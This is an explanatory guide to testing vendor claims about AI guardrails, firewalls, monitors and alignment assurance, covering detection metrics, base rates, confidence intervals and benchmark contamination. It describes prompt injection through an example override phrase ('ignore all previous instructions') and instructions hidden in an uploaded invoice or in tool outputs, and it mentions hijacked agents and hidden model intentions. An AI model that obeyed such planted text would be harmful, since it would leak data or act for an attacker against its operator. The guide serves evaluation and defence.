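# How buyers and regulators can test vendor claims about AI safety tools

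## What do AI safety tools promise, and why is it hard for a buyer to check?

Commercial AI safety tools are products and services that companies buy to keep an AI system from doing harm, such as leaking customer records or obeying a stranger's instructions. Most are used with a large language model (LLM), an AI model that produces text and, increasingly, operates other software. Customers often get the model from one company and the safety tool from another, and the evidence that the tool works usually comes from its seller.

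A *guardrail* is software outside or around an AI model that checks its inputs or outputs and blocks, changes or flags some of them. An *AI firewall* is a commercial guardrail product that sits between users, AI models, data sources and tools. A *monitor* watches what an AI system does and raises alerts, and it may also block. *Alignment assurance* is a product or service that offers evidence that an AI system does not pursue unintended or harmful aims. Vendors often bundle several of these under one name, but following a single request makes them easier to tell apart.

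### One request through a company chatbot

Suppose an insurer runs a chatbot that can look up policies and send email. A customer asks it to check their policy details "and ignore all previous instructions", a request the consultancy ML6 uses as an example. The second half is a *prompt injection*, text that tries to make an AI system follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. It can work because the model receives the insurer's instructions and the customer's words as one stream of text, with no reliable mark of which has authority. Someone other than the customer could also plant the same words, for example in a garage's repair invoice that the customer uploads in good faith.

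Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* uses a wider definition of prompt injection, which includes even a legitimate user's input if it changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. Two vendors who both report results on "prompt injection" may therefore have counted different things.

An input guardrail checks the request first. Cloudflare's *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI* describes a product that can block a prompt before it reaches the model, or log it for someone to review. At this stage the guardrail has the text of the prompt but no information about what the model will do with it.

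If the prompt gets through, the chatbot may call a tool, here the policy database. MintMCP sells a guardrail that screens both what the AI system sends to a tool and what the tool returns. The invoice with the hidden instruction could enter at this stage without ever passing through the chat window. The chatbot then writes its reply. *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (Meiri, 2026) describes Akamai's AI firewall as evaluating both prompts and responses, with the customer choosing whether to monitor, modify or deny what it detects. An output check might catch another person's policy number in the reply, but it would not reveal that the chatbot had already emailed the file to somebody.

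CrowdStrike's monitor, *Falcon Guardian*, links prompts to the processes and system actions that follow on the machine, so a security team could trace an email back to the sentence that caused it. However, some of the harm may already have happened when the alert arrives. Some monitors can also intervene. SiliconANGLE's *Finding big money for AI and a smaller world for security* (2026) reports that the start-up Straiker showed a button for killing misbehaving agents (AI systems that act through tools) at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. The article's author works for a firm that counts Straiker as a client.

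Alignment assurance checks whether the chatbot would, without any attacker involved, do something like mislead customers to keep payouts low. It has no fixed place in the request because a single request gives almost no evidence of this. The provider has to examine the model before launch or its conduct over many conversations. The boundary with monitoring is blurry in practice. SiliconANGLE describes Certiv as an "agent assurance" firm, and Certiv monitors behaviour and intent. Behaviour leaves records, but the vendor has to infer intent.

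### Four kinds of claim

The most familiar claims are about performance. CrowdStrike advertises 99% "detection efficacy of prompt attacks" for Falcon Guardian and, in a footnote, gives internal benchmark testing as the source. It doesn't give a false-positive rate (the share of harmless cases that a tool wrongly blocks or flags) beside the number. This omission matters because a filter that blocked every message would detect 100% of attacks. To support the claim, a vendor would have to show which attacks it used, who decided what counted as an attack, and how many harmless messages the tool stopped at the same setting. It would also need to test the tool on held-out cases, which it had not seen and so could not have used for training or tuning. Mindgard's *The Guardrail Credibility Gap* tells buyers to ask about overlap between test and training data. It adds that 97% on a vendor's preferred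 benchmark is a very different claim from 97% against adaptive attackers, who change approach after seeing how the defence responds. The advice is sound, though Mindgard sells security testing and profits from such doubts.

Coverage claims concern the range of dangers that a tool addresses, and the usual yardstick is a list from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that ranks software risks. Its 2026 list for LLM applications, as SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* sets it out, runs:

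1. prompt injection
2. sensitive information disclosure
3. excessive agency (an AI system with more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs)
4. supply chain risks
5. data and model poisoning
6. unbounded consumption
7. misinformation
8. hidden context exposure
9. vector and embedding weaknesses
10. improper output handling

The compilers of the OWASP GenAI Security Project's list gave practitioners' votes about 75% of the weight and a set of 7,714 recorded incidents the other 25%, according to Cyber Security News. The list ranks concerns but includes no test that a product could pass. Companies that sell products to address the listed risks also help fund the project, which announced F5 and WitnessAI as sponsors in the same release that promoted the new edition (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2026).

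Meiri, who works at Akamai, links the company's firewall to the 2026 list but says only that it protects against "a broad range of AI-specific risks". CrowdStrike (2025) made a broader claim, announcing a platform that "secures every layer of enterprise AI". OWASP discourages any claim of full coverage of its older list for web applications "because it's simply untrue", since tools cannot comprehensively detect some of those risks, such as insecure design. The same reasoning applies to the 2026 list. Data poisoning happens before the insurer's first customer uses the chatbot, and excessive agency depends on the permissions the insurer gave it. An honest coverage claim would give a test result for each risk the tool covers and state plainly which risks it does not.

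Vendors also claim that their tools meet standards. The strong form of this claim is "certified", which means a recognised body has formally stated that a product or organisation meets a written standard. Other wording is softer. For example, Akamai's *Firewall for AI* lists meeting AI governance and compliance standards among the product's features. A buyer needs to know which standard is meant, which body checked, and which product version and settings it examined. Even then, the standard may cover how the vendor runs its business, not whether the firewall stops attacks.

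"No misalignment found" is a claim of absence, and it is the hardest kind of claim to support. A marketing officer at RapidFort, which sells vetted software packages, made a similar claim about software flaws. The officer told SiliconANGLE that the company holds packages back for four weeks, which "guarantees that any issue will already have been discovered" by other users. The wait does lower the risk, but it can't guarantee that users will have discovered a flaw designed to stay dormant for five weeks.

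The value of a clean result depends on how likely the tests were to find a problem if there was one. Suppose the insurer thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that its model has a hidden harmful tendency, and the assurance provider's tests would expose it half the time and never raise a false alarm. A clean report then lowers the chance to one in nineteen. If the tests would expose it only one time in ten, the chance is still one in eleven, and the insurer has paid for very little information. So the evidence to ask for is a record of the same tests finding problems that someone had planted.

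### Why competition does not sort good tools from bad

If buyers skip this checking, bad tools can succeed in the market while good ones fail. In *The Market for "Lemons"*, the economist George Akerlof (1970) showed how this can happen, using the example of used cars ("lemon" is American slang for a bad one). The owner has learned how good the car is but the buyer cannot tell, so good and bad cars have to sell at the same price.

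In a dollar version of his model, cars are worth anywhere from $0 to $2,000 to their owners, evenly spread, and each is worth 50% more to a buyer. If the going price is $1,200, owners whose cars are worth more than that to them keep them. The cars left on offer are worth an average of $600 to their owners and $900 to buyers, so buyers refuse to pay $1,200. If the price drops to $900, owners withdraw more of the better cars. The average value to owners of those still on offer falls to $450, and buyers will pay only $675. At any price *p* up to $2,000, the average car on offer is worth *p*/2 to its owner and 3*p*/4 to a buyer, so buyers will never pay *p*. Nobody trades, even though with full information the sale of any car could have left both sides better off.

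The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson used the argument in his 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard* to explain why bad security products tend to drive out good ones. In his example, 100 good cars are worth $3,000 each and 100 lemons are worth $1,000 each. Buyers who expect even odds offer $2,000, so owners of good cars withdraw, and the price drops to $1,000 with only lemons on sale. A software vendor, unlike a car owner, decides how good to make its product, but it faces the same pressure. A company that spends an extra year making its guardrail harder to fool cannot charge more for it if customers cannot see the difference. Anderson added that the people who choose a product are often not the ones who suffer when it fails. Managers knowingly buy mediocre products from big names because that is safest for their jobs, and corporate lawyers praise this as "due diligence".

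Akerlof listed remedies including guarantees, brand names and licensing, and security vendors have tried guarantees. Woods (2023) studied products that protect laptops and other devices, using ratings collected by the research firm Gartner. Vendors offered warranties with 23% of these products, and buyers rated those products higher than the rest, at 4.81 against 4.46. Woods treats a warranty as a costly signal of quality. But the ratings measure customer satisfaction, and a satisfied customer may simply not have been attacked.

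*The Market for Silver Bullets* (Grigg, 2008) rejects Akerlof and Anderson's shared premise that the seller has the information the buyer lacks. The seller may lack it too. In Grigg's example, anyone can check that a burglar alarm arms and beeps, but nobody can easily check that it reduces burglaries. A burglar hired to test it may be incompetent or unrepresentative, and real burglars look for whatever the test missed.

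Grigg also wrote down what a buyer would need to know. If an attack costs *C* and happens with probability *p*, a tool that cuts the cost by a fraction *S* and the probability by a fraction *s* has a benefit of *Cp*(*S* + *s* − *sS*). For an attack that would cost $1 million and has a 5% chance of happening, a tool that cuts the cost by a fifth and the probability by half is worth $30,000. The calculation is simple but useless in practice, because neither the buyer nor the seller knows *S* or *s*.

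So buyers decide on other grounds, and in Grigg's account the main one is avoiding blame. If three companies each use a different security product and one suffers a breach, the other two can point to the products it lacked. Each company can protect itself from blame by buying what the others have, until all three own the same set and call it best practice. After that, it is risky to drop a useless product or to add a better one that nobody else has.

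There is little evidence for choosing between the two accounts, and Grigg admitted that the support offered was anecdotal. In Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010), Grigg quoted a survey by the research firm Forrester in which nearly all companies rated their security controls as equally effective, regardless of how many incidents they had suffered. Grigg conceded that this does not settle the matter, and the finding concerns only buyers. Debate Security's *Cybersecurity Technology Efficacy* (2020), based on more than 100 interviews, about half of them with chief information security officers, supported Akerlof's account. About 90% of the interviewees saw a problem with how well security technology works, but none could point to a common definition of working well. One officer said "we buy it, and then we cross our fingers". However, a security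 vendor, Garrison Technology, funded the study, and the interviewees endorsed the economic explanation after the interviewer had presented it to them.

For AI tools, Grigg's account fits better on the question the insurer cares about most, which is how many real attacks will get through next year. The guardrail vendor does not know, because it has not seen the insurer's traffic or the attacks that people will write after the product ships, and the insurer may replace the model behind the guardrail in the meantime. Experience does little to correct the vendor's guess. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP noted that prompt injection would not make the top ten on incident counts alone, and explained that teams fight it hard, so few clean exploits reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if successful injections went unnoticed. Vendors of alignment assurance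 know even less. They have no settled way to measure the true rate of harmful aims, so they can hardly be hiding it.

Anderson's account still explains part of the problem. A vendor knows which test cases it used, whether it tuned the product on them, and how many harmless messages the product blocked in those tests. A buyer can demand those facts in a contract. The insurer also has its own traffic, which the vendor lacks, and can count false alarms on it. It matters which account applies because disclosure is a good remedy when the vendor knows the answer, but if nobody knows it, someone has to run a new test.

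### Who sells, who buys, and what for

Gartner (2026) forecast in August that customers would spend $2.8 billion on securing AI in 2026, up 83% from 2025, and $4.8 billion in 2027. Of the 2026 total, $508 million would go to securing AI applications and $251 million to AI gateways, which control the traffic between applications and models. These numbers are rough. The August forecast put spending on AI governance platforms at $275 million, while Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) had put 2026 spending on AI governance at $492 million six months earlier.

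The sellers include established security and network companies, such as CrowdStrike, Akamai, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, and many start-ups. Larger companies have bought some of these start-ups. Check Point, for example, now owns Lakera, an early specialist in detecting prompt injection, according to Superblocks' *13 Best Generative AI Security Tools I Compared for 2026*.

The buyers are security chiefs and compliance officers. NSS Labs (2026), a company that tests security products, wrote two guides for them with Amazon Web Services, F5 and Microsoft, which describe guardrails as controls that "enforce policy, protect data, and produce audit evidence". Audit evidence is a selling point in its own right. CrowdStrike offers its monitor's logs as "audit trails for compliance", and Gartner expects AI regulation to reach 75% of the world's economies by 2030 and to drive the purchase of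 governance platforms.

The same problems exist in cybersecurity. In 2020, Debate Security described security buyers' incentive as solving immediate problems and doing "enough to comply", and the World Economic Forum's *How used-cars sales explain the cybersecurity market* (2020) listed boards' reliance on compliance-driven frameworks among the pressures on security chiefs. This is roughly what we would expect from Grigg's argument about blame. An auditor can confirm in an afternoon that the insurer has a guardrail and keeps its logs. Finding out whether the guardrail would have caught the invoice takes a test that the audit may not require, and some software contracts forbid customers to publish the results of such tests.

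## What does a detection rate tell a buyer, and what does it leave out?

When a guardrail sorts prompts into harmful and harmless, each decision has one of four outcomes. If the insurer's guardrail blocks the garage invoice with the hidden instruction, that is a true positive (TP). If it lets the invoice through, that is a false negative (FN), or miss. Blocking a customer's ordinary question is a false positive (FP), and letting it through is a true negative (TN). Most performance figures that vendors quote are ratios of the counts of these outcomes.

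| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (also "recall") | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of harmful cases that the tool catches |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of harmless cases that the tool wrongly blocks or flags |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of the tool's alerts that are correct |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all cases | Share of all decisions that are correct |
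| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | Harmonic mean of precision and detection rate |

The detection rate uses only harmful cases, so a vendor can calculate it without testing a harmless prompt. F1 is an average of precision and the detection rate that stays low if either is low. Its formula doesn't include true negatives.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) gave language models about 1,400 items to moderate, roughly half of them harmful. Llama 3.1 8B had a high detection rate, catching 92% of the harmful items, but it also flagged 85% of the harmless ones. OLMo 2 7B flagged only 10% of the harmless items but missed 54% of the harmful ones. Their overall accuracies, 54% for Llama and 68% for OLMo, don't show that Llama's errors were mostly false alarms while OLMo's were mostly missed harmful items.

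### Where the alert threshold sits

Most detectors give each prompt a score, say from 0 to 1, and raise an alert when the score reaches a threshold that the vendor or customer sets. Because the scores of harmful and harmless prompts overlap, lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless prompts.

The same detector can have very different detection rates on the same test, all of them correct, depending on the threshold at which it flags an input. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested prompt-injection detectors on the outputs of an AI agent's tools, such as calendar entries and bank records. At its default threshold, an open detector called PIGuard caught just under three quarters of the injections in one benchmark (a fixed public test set) and wrongly flagged 20% of the harmless outputs. When the threshold was set so that PIGuard flagged only 1% of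 harmless outputs, it caught 2.1% of the injections.

A buyer therefore needs both rates measured at the threshold the product will use. Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds in one number, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC helps in comparing detectors, but it doesn't give either rate at the threshold the buyer will use.

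Sometimes no threshold is good enough. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained three detectors and tried the full range of thresholds on harmless prompts about security topics from public collections. No setting kept F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging 10% or fewer of those prompts. The lowest average rate any of the three designs reached was about 23%. This happens because some harmless prompts score as high as many attacks. On a broader set of harmless lookalikes, one detector gave 32% of them a score of 0.9 or more. A threshold high enough to let those prompts through would also let many attacks through.

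The false alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per output or per task. If an agent passes ten tool results through the guardrail during a task, and each has an independent 1% chance of setting off a false alarm, about 9.6% of harmless tasks will have at least one. In Liu's test, a detector that flagged 3.5% of harmless outputs would have stopped 12.4% of tasks.

### When attacks are rare

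Suppose the insurer's chatbot receives 200,000 prompts a day, and 0.1% of them, or 200, are harmful. The guardrail has a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate, so it catches 190 of the harmful prompts and wrongly flags 1,998 of the 199,800 harmless ones. Only 190 of its 2,188 alerts are correct, a precision of about 8.7%.

Accuracy is a misleading measure here because only 0.1% of prompts warrant an alert. The guardrail makes the right decision on 99.0% of prompts, but a product that never raised an alert would be right on 99.9%.

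Precision is *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*), where *b* is the base rate (the share of traffic that is harmful), *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-positive rate. The effect of the base rate is easier to see with odds. An alert multiplies the odds that a prompt is harmful by *d*/*f*, which is 95 here. In the insurer's traffic, the odds start at 1 to 999 and an alert raises them to 95 to 999, so a flagged prompt is still much more likely to be harmless than harmful. In a test set where one prompt in ten is harmful, the odds start at 1 to 9 and an alert raises them to 95 to 9.

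The same guardrail gives these results on 200,000 prompts:

| Base rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 190 of 200 | 1,998 | 8.7% | 0.16 |
| 1% | 1,900 of 2,000 | 1,980 | 49.0% | 0.65 |
| 10% | 19,000 of 20,000 | 1,800 | 91.3% | 0.93 |
| 50% | 95,000 of 100,000 | 1,000 | 99.0% | 0.97 |

A vendor that tests on a set with 10% attacks can honestly report 91% precision for a product whose alerts will be wrong more than nine times in ten at the insurer. A 10% share is also low for a test set. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviews eleven evaluations of tools that search agents' records for signs of an attack or other abnormal behaviour. In the test sets that also included normal cases, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the total, and no evaluation varied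 that share to see how the results changed.

When Abbasi and colleagues varied the attack rate, a detector with a respectable AUROC of 0.879 had a precision of only 7.6% at a 2% attack rate, or about twelve false alerts for every real one. Shire and Kim calculated that their best detector's precision would fall from 89% to 7% if attacks fell from one prompt in ten to one in a thousand. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) found that precision also collapsed at a base rate of 5% when language models looked for hidden intentions in other models' answers.

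This problem is not specific to AI. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same argument about software that watches computer systems for break-ins, and concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor. In the insurer's case, improving detection from 95% to 100% would raise precision only from 8.7% to 9.1%, while keeping detection at 95% and cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to nearly 49%. A buyer comparing products that advertise 95% and 99% detection is therefore probably looking at the less important number. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, give almost the same example for deepfake detectors, with 90% detection, 1% false alarms and a precision of 8.3%.

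A tool with low precision can still be useful. Someone who reads only the guardrail's alerts sees about 1% of the insurer's traffic and finds 190 of the 200 attacks. How much the false alarms matter depends on what happens after each alert. If staff spend three minutes reviewing each one, 2,188 alerts take about 109 hours a day, which is full-time work for about fourteen people. If the guardrail blocks prompts automatically, it refuses nearly 2,000 legitimate ones every day. But if an alert only makes the chatbot ask for confirmation before it sends an email, the insurer may accept ten false alarms for each real attack.

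The insurer won't know its base rate until it measures it, and attackers can change that rate suddenly, so it makes sense to calculate precision at several plausible rates. The formula assumes that *d* and *f* stay the same as attacks become rarer, which holds only if the harmless prompts in the test resemble the insurer's own. In Abbasi and colleagues' experiment, changing the mix of easy and difficult harmless cases moved precision between 3.9% and 11.7% with the attack rate fixed at 2%.

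### The same F1 with 1 or 39 false suspects

F1 takes false alarms into account, but it can still fail to reveal that a tool raises many of them, as *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) shows. Flynt simulated 51 days of company records, including logins, emails and chat messages, and asked ten language models to find the employees who had become a threat. Each model first picked out suspects, then investigated them more closely before giving a verdict.

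DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B both scored an F1 of 0.80. Both correctly accused the two employees who counted as real threats in the scoring and wrongly accused a third, the victim of a phone scam, which gave them a detection rate of 100% and a precision of two thirds. At the earlier stage, however, DeepSeek had flagged 1 of 48 innocent employees, a false-positive rate of 0.021. Llama had flagged 39 of the 48, a rate of 0.813, so a company using it would have had to investigate 41 people to catch two.

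The F1 of 0.80 rests on three accusations at a single imaginary company, so it is weak evidence of which model is better in general. The F1 formula isn't the whole problem. At the first stage, F1 was 0.80 for DeepSeek and 0.09 for Llama, which would have revealed the difference, but the headline score was calculated at the end of the process, after the laborious work of clearing innocent people. Guardrails can also have stages, such as a fast filter that passes doubtful prompts to a slower model or a person, so a buyer should ask at which stage the vendor measured its figures.

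### How many test cases a claim needs

Suppose a vendor's guardrail blocks 97 of 100 test attacks. The best estimate of its detection rate is 97%, but it might have blocked 94 or 99 of another hundred attacks of the same kind. The Clopper-Pearson method gives a 95% confidence interval for the true rate. The lower end is the rate at which a score of 97 or better would happen only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which a score of 97 or worse would be equally rare. For 97 out of 100, the interval runs from about 91.5% to 99.4%, so the guardrail might miss one attack in 12 or fewer than one in 150.

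A larger test narrows the range, but slowly. A result of 970 out of 1,000 gives about 95.7% to 98.0%. Small differences between products therefore mean very little in small tests. Suppose the first vendor's product blocks 97 of 100 attacks and a rival blocks 94 of the same 100. The best case for the first vendor is that its product caught every attack the rival caught, plus three more. Even then, if the products were equally good, all three differences would favour the same product a quarter of the time, just as three tosses of a fair coin all land the same way a quarter of the time.

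False-positive rates need even more care, because the insurer will apply them to a very large number of prompts. Two false alarms in a test of 200 harmless prompts is a rate of 1%, with an interval from about 0.12% to 3.6%. On the insurer's traffic, that means between 240 and 7,100 false alarms a day. A test of 200 harmless prompts is therefore too small to show how many reviewers the insurer would need.

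A test with no errors at all looks like the best possible result, but it also leaves a margin. If the true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of getting through *n* cases without an error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This result is called the rule of three, and drug-safety specialists use it for side effects that no patient in a trial has had, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

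Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to safety tests of AI models. A clean result on 520 prompts, the size of a widely used benchmark, puts the upper limit on the rate of harmful answers at 0.57%, or about one in 174. If the true rate were one in 1,000, a test of that size would come back clean 59% of the time. Such tests can still support weaker claims, and 299 clean results are enough for a claim that harm occurs in fewer than 1% of cases.

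A vendor that claims fewer than one error in 100,000 needs about 300,000 cases without an error to support the claim (Kaur's exact figure is 299,572). With one error, it would need around 474,000. The buyer also has to ask whether the rate is per prompt or per attack. If the vendor means wrong decisions per prompt, the insurer's traffic supplies enough cases in a day and a half, although checking them at ten seconds each would take more than 800 hours. If it means missed attacks per attack, the insurer would need 300,000 attacks, which would take over four years at 200 a day. A few thousand test attacks are too few to support a claim of fewer than one miss in 100,000.

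All these calculations assume that the cases are independent, but test attacks often aren't. Testers commonly write a few dozen templates and several variations of each, and a guardrail that recognises one variation will probably recognise the others. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average number of variations per template and *ρ* measures how alike their results are. With 25 variations and a modest *ρ* of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 520 prompts then count as roughly 150 independent ones, and a test with no misses rules out only miss rates above about 2%.

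*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) also applies the Clopper-Pearson method to language models and points to another weakness. When a test finds no harmful output, the lower limit is zero, so the interval can't distinguish a model that never fails from one that fails too rarely for the test to detect.

### Correct figures that mislead

A confidence interval accounts only for random variation in sampling cases of the same kind. A vendor can run a large test, do the arithmetic correctly and still give the buyer a false impression because of which cases the test included.

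One cause is contamination, where the vendor has trained or tuned the product on the test data. Liu found a case in PIGuard, which ranked first of fifteen detectors on BIPIA, a public collection of emails, tables and code with planted instructions. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the BIPIA injections at a 1% false-positive rate, and Liu found 1,116 BIPIA inputs in its published training data. The 95.1% covers only attacks that were absent from the training data, so PIGuard's makers could fairly have called the test held-out. But those attacks came from the same source as the training examples and appeared in the same kinds of email and table. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks that PIGuard's makers had not drawn on, it caught 2.1%, as mentioned earlier.

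PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of the 62 attacks from another collection, InjecAgent, but as short prompts. When Liu hid all 62 attacks inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with attacks it had seen in training and 55.8% of those with attacks it had not. The comparison is rough because only nine attacks were unseen, but it suggests that a detector can gain more from having seen a test's format than from having seen its exact words. A vendor's assurance that it removed duplicates is therefore weak evidence, and a buyer should want test cases from a different source.

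Outsiders can rarely do this kind of audit. Only two of the fifteen detectors had public training data that Liu could examine. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten guardrail models and reported a "generalization gap" of 57.2 percentage points, but could not establish whether the cause was overfitting to public benchmarks, contaminated training data, or something else. A vendor can also create a milder form of the problem without any training, by choosing the alert threshold after seeing the test results. This fits the product to the test, while the buyer will have to set the threshold without knowing the results in advance.

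Even uncontaminated test data can mislead a buyer if it is unlike the buyer's traffic. One of the insurer's customers might write "ignore my last message, the claim is for the other car", and another might ask how thieves open locked cars. If the vendor's harmless test prompts are requests for recipes and travel tips, its false-positive rate is of little use for predicting whether the tool will wrongly flag these messages. In one of Liu's examples, PIGuard gave the highest possible injection score to a tool output that contained only a notice that a password had been updated. Another detector flagged about 1% of ordinary emails but 30% of harmless tool outputs in one agent benchmark and 67% in another.

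Vendors can also reduce false alarms on their own test without reducing them elsewhere. Shire and Kim tried to reduce false alarms by adding 419 harmless prompts with security vocabulary to the training data. One detector's false-positive rate fell from 48% to 0.1% on harmless test prompts they had written in a similar style, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on harmless prompts from public collections. A vendor could truthfully report only the first result even though its customers still had the problem.

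Mismatch is harder to measure for attacks. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attack traffic, so nobody can say how closely the benchmarks resemble it. Abbasi and colleagues compared two benchmarks with each other. Detectors trained on one set of agent records did no better than chance at identifying the hijacked agents in the other, although one of the same designs was nearly perfect when they trained and tested it within the second set.

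Wrong labels can also make a detection rate misleading. Somebody decides which test cases are harmful, and scorers treat those decisions as correct. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 prompts labeled harmful in a test are actually harmless. A perfect guardrail would flag only the other 950 and score 95%. A guardrail that scores 99% would rank higher, even though it must have flagged at least 40 harmless prompts.

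Public benchmarks may well contain errors on this scale. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a guardrail model, describes a review of 1,420 cases that the model seemed to have got wrong. The reviewers judged that 77% of its apparent misses were mislabelled, for example because the benchmark had counted obvious exaggeration as harmful. They accepted nearly all of its false alarms as real mistakes, which makes the review more believable. *GLiGuard* (2026), on another guardrail model, also attributes a substantial share of apparent errors to ambiguous or arguably wrong labels.

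In both cases the makers were judging their own product's failures, which skews the result even if they were scrupulous. Correcting labels only where the product lost a point can never lower its score, because nobody checks the points it gained from wrong labels. It is fairer to recheck a random sample of all the cases, with reviewers who can't see the original labels or the product's decisions. Hu did something close to this with 150 items and two AI models as judges. The models' agreement with the existing labels was 0.89 and 0.87, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is reassuring, though the two models may make the same mistakes.

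What counts as harmful also depends on the customer. An insurer's fraud team may need the chatbot to discuss staged accidents in detail, but a benchmark that labels all such talk as harmful would give higher scores to tools that block it.

Accurate labels matter most when the insurer measures the tool on live traffic, because almost all of that traffic is harmless. If reviewers mistake one harmless prompt in a thousand for an attack, they add about 200 false attacks to the 200 real ones. The guardrail correctly lets nearly all of the false ones through, but these are counted as misses, so its measured detection rate drops from 95% to about 48%.

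## What have comparisons of guardrail products found?

Comparisons that run several guardrails on the same cases are more useful than vendors' separate figures, because each vendor can pick a test that suits its own product. A public research centre, universities, consultants and competing vendors have all published such comparisons. Their results often conflict, mostly because they used different test cases, set the products to different levels of strictness, and disagreed about what counts as harmful.

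### Rankings of open models

Bassani and Sanchez (2024), at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, combined 40 safety datasets into GuardBench. As of October 2025, its leaderboard ranked 15 guardrail models that anyone can download. The tests use more than 30,000 English prompts, 33,000 English conversations, and prompts in German, French, Italian and Spanish. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 8B came first with an average F1 of 86.4 out of 100, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 1B came last with 70.8. (The "8B" and "1B" give a model's size in billions of parameters, the numbers it learns in training.)

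The centre is a public body with no guardrail to sell, so it has less reason than most to favour a product. But the leaderboard shows only F1 scores, so a buyer can't tell how many harmless prompts a model flagged, and it includes no commercial cloud filters. IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reported that IBM held six of the top ten places and gave its best F1 scores as "86% and 85%", which a hurried reader could mistake for detection rates.

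Language made a large difference for some models. MD-Judge, from OpenSafetyLab, came sixth on English prompts with an F1 of 86, but eleventh overall because it scored between 66 and 72 in the other four languages. Granite Guardian lost only about five points, although IBM says it trained the model on English alone.

In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that benchmarks like these overlook industry-specific dangers. They collected more than 150 safety policies covering eight areas, including finance, law and human resources, and had AI models write over 100,000 test cases from them. Each harmful case has a harmless counterpart on the same topic. They tested 19 guardrails, including two commercial cloud filters. Granite Guardian 3B caught 86% of the harmful finance cases, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails caught 53%, and Microsoft's Azure Content Safety caught none.

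Azure's failure to flag money laundering is unsurprising, since its content categories are hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The result is still useful to an insurer that had assumed "content safety" included financial crime. It is weaker evidence of how any of these products would handle real customers, who don't write like an AI model instructed to break a particular rule. False alarms were also common on the harmless counterparts. In the social media cases, the 19 models' average precision was 70% and their average detection rate was 48%. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases, this means roughly one harmless case in five was wrongly flagged.

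Two of the nine authors worked at Virtue AI, a guardrail company. The company and several US government agencies helped fund the research. None of the 19 products was Virtue AI's.

One of Kang and colleagues' findings is probably an artefact of F1. They report that Llama Guard 3 1B beat the 8B version, with an average F1 of 48.5 against 42.3, and conclude that larger models aren't always better. But the smaller model's detection rate was between 44% and 53% in every area, and its F1 was between 46 and 52. Tossing a coin for each case would give about 50 on both measures. The larger model missed many harmful cases, which lowered its F1 so much that it ranked below a model that appears to be guessing.

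### Dedicated guards against general-purpose models

An ordinary language model can be told to do the same job as a specialised guardrail, so a buyer might ask whether it needs the specialised product. In September 2026, Hu compared four open guardrail models with six general-purpose models on the same set of about 1,200 items from six public benchmarks. The study used publicly funded computers and some free credits from OpenAI.

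All four guardrails had false-alarm rates below 33%, the average for the general-purpose models. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items, and Google's ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, and many of the items it missed fell outside them. The training data for two of the guardrails, WildGuard and Aegis, overlapped with the benchmarks of the same names, and Hu reported those results separately.

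Hu also gives a formula for choosing between a model that misses attacks and one that raises false alarms. If *b* is the base rate, *f* the false-positive rate, *m* the share of harmful items missed, and *λ* the number of times worse a miss is than a false alarm, the expected cost per item is

(1 − *b*)*f* + *bλm*

On a slightly larger set of items, Gemma 2 9B wrongly flagged 27.2% of the harmless ones and missed 7.5% of the harmful ones. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini wrongly flagged 5.7% and missed 24.9%. At the insurer's base rate of 0.1%, Gemma is the better choice only if a miss does more than about 1,200 times as much harm as a false alarm. That might be true of a stolen customer file but is unlikely to be true of a rude reply. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, a 2026 comparison of 14 models on 79,331 samples, treats the detection rate as the critical metric on the grounds that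 missing harmful content is the greater risk. With attacks this rare, choosing by detection rate could lead the insurer to a product with so many false alarms that it would soon switch it off.

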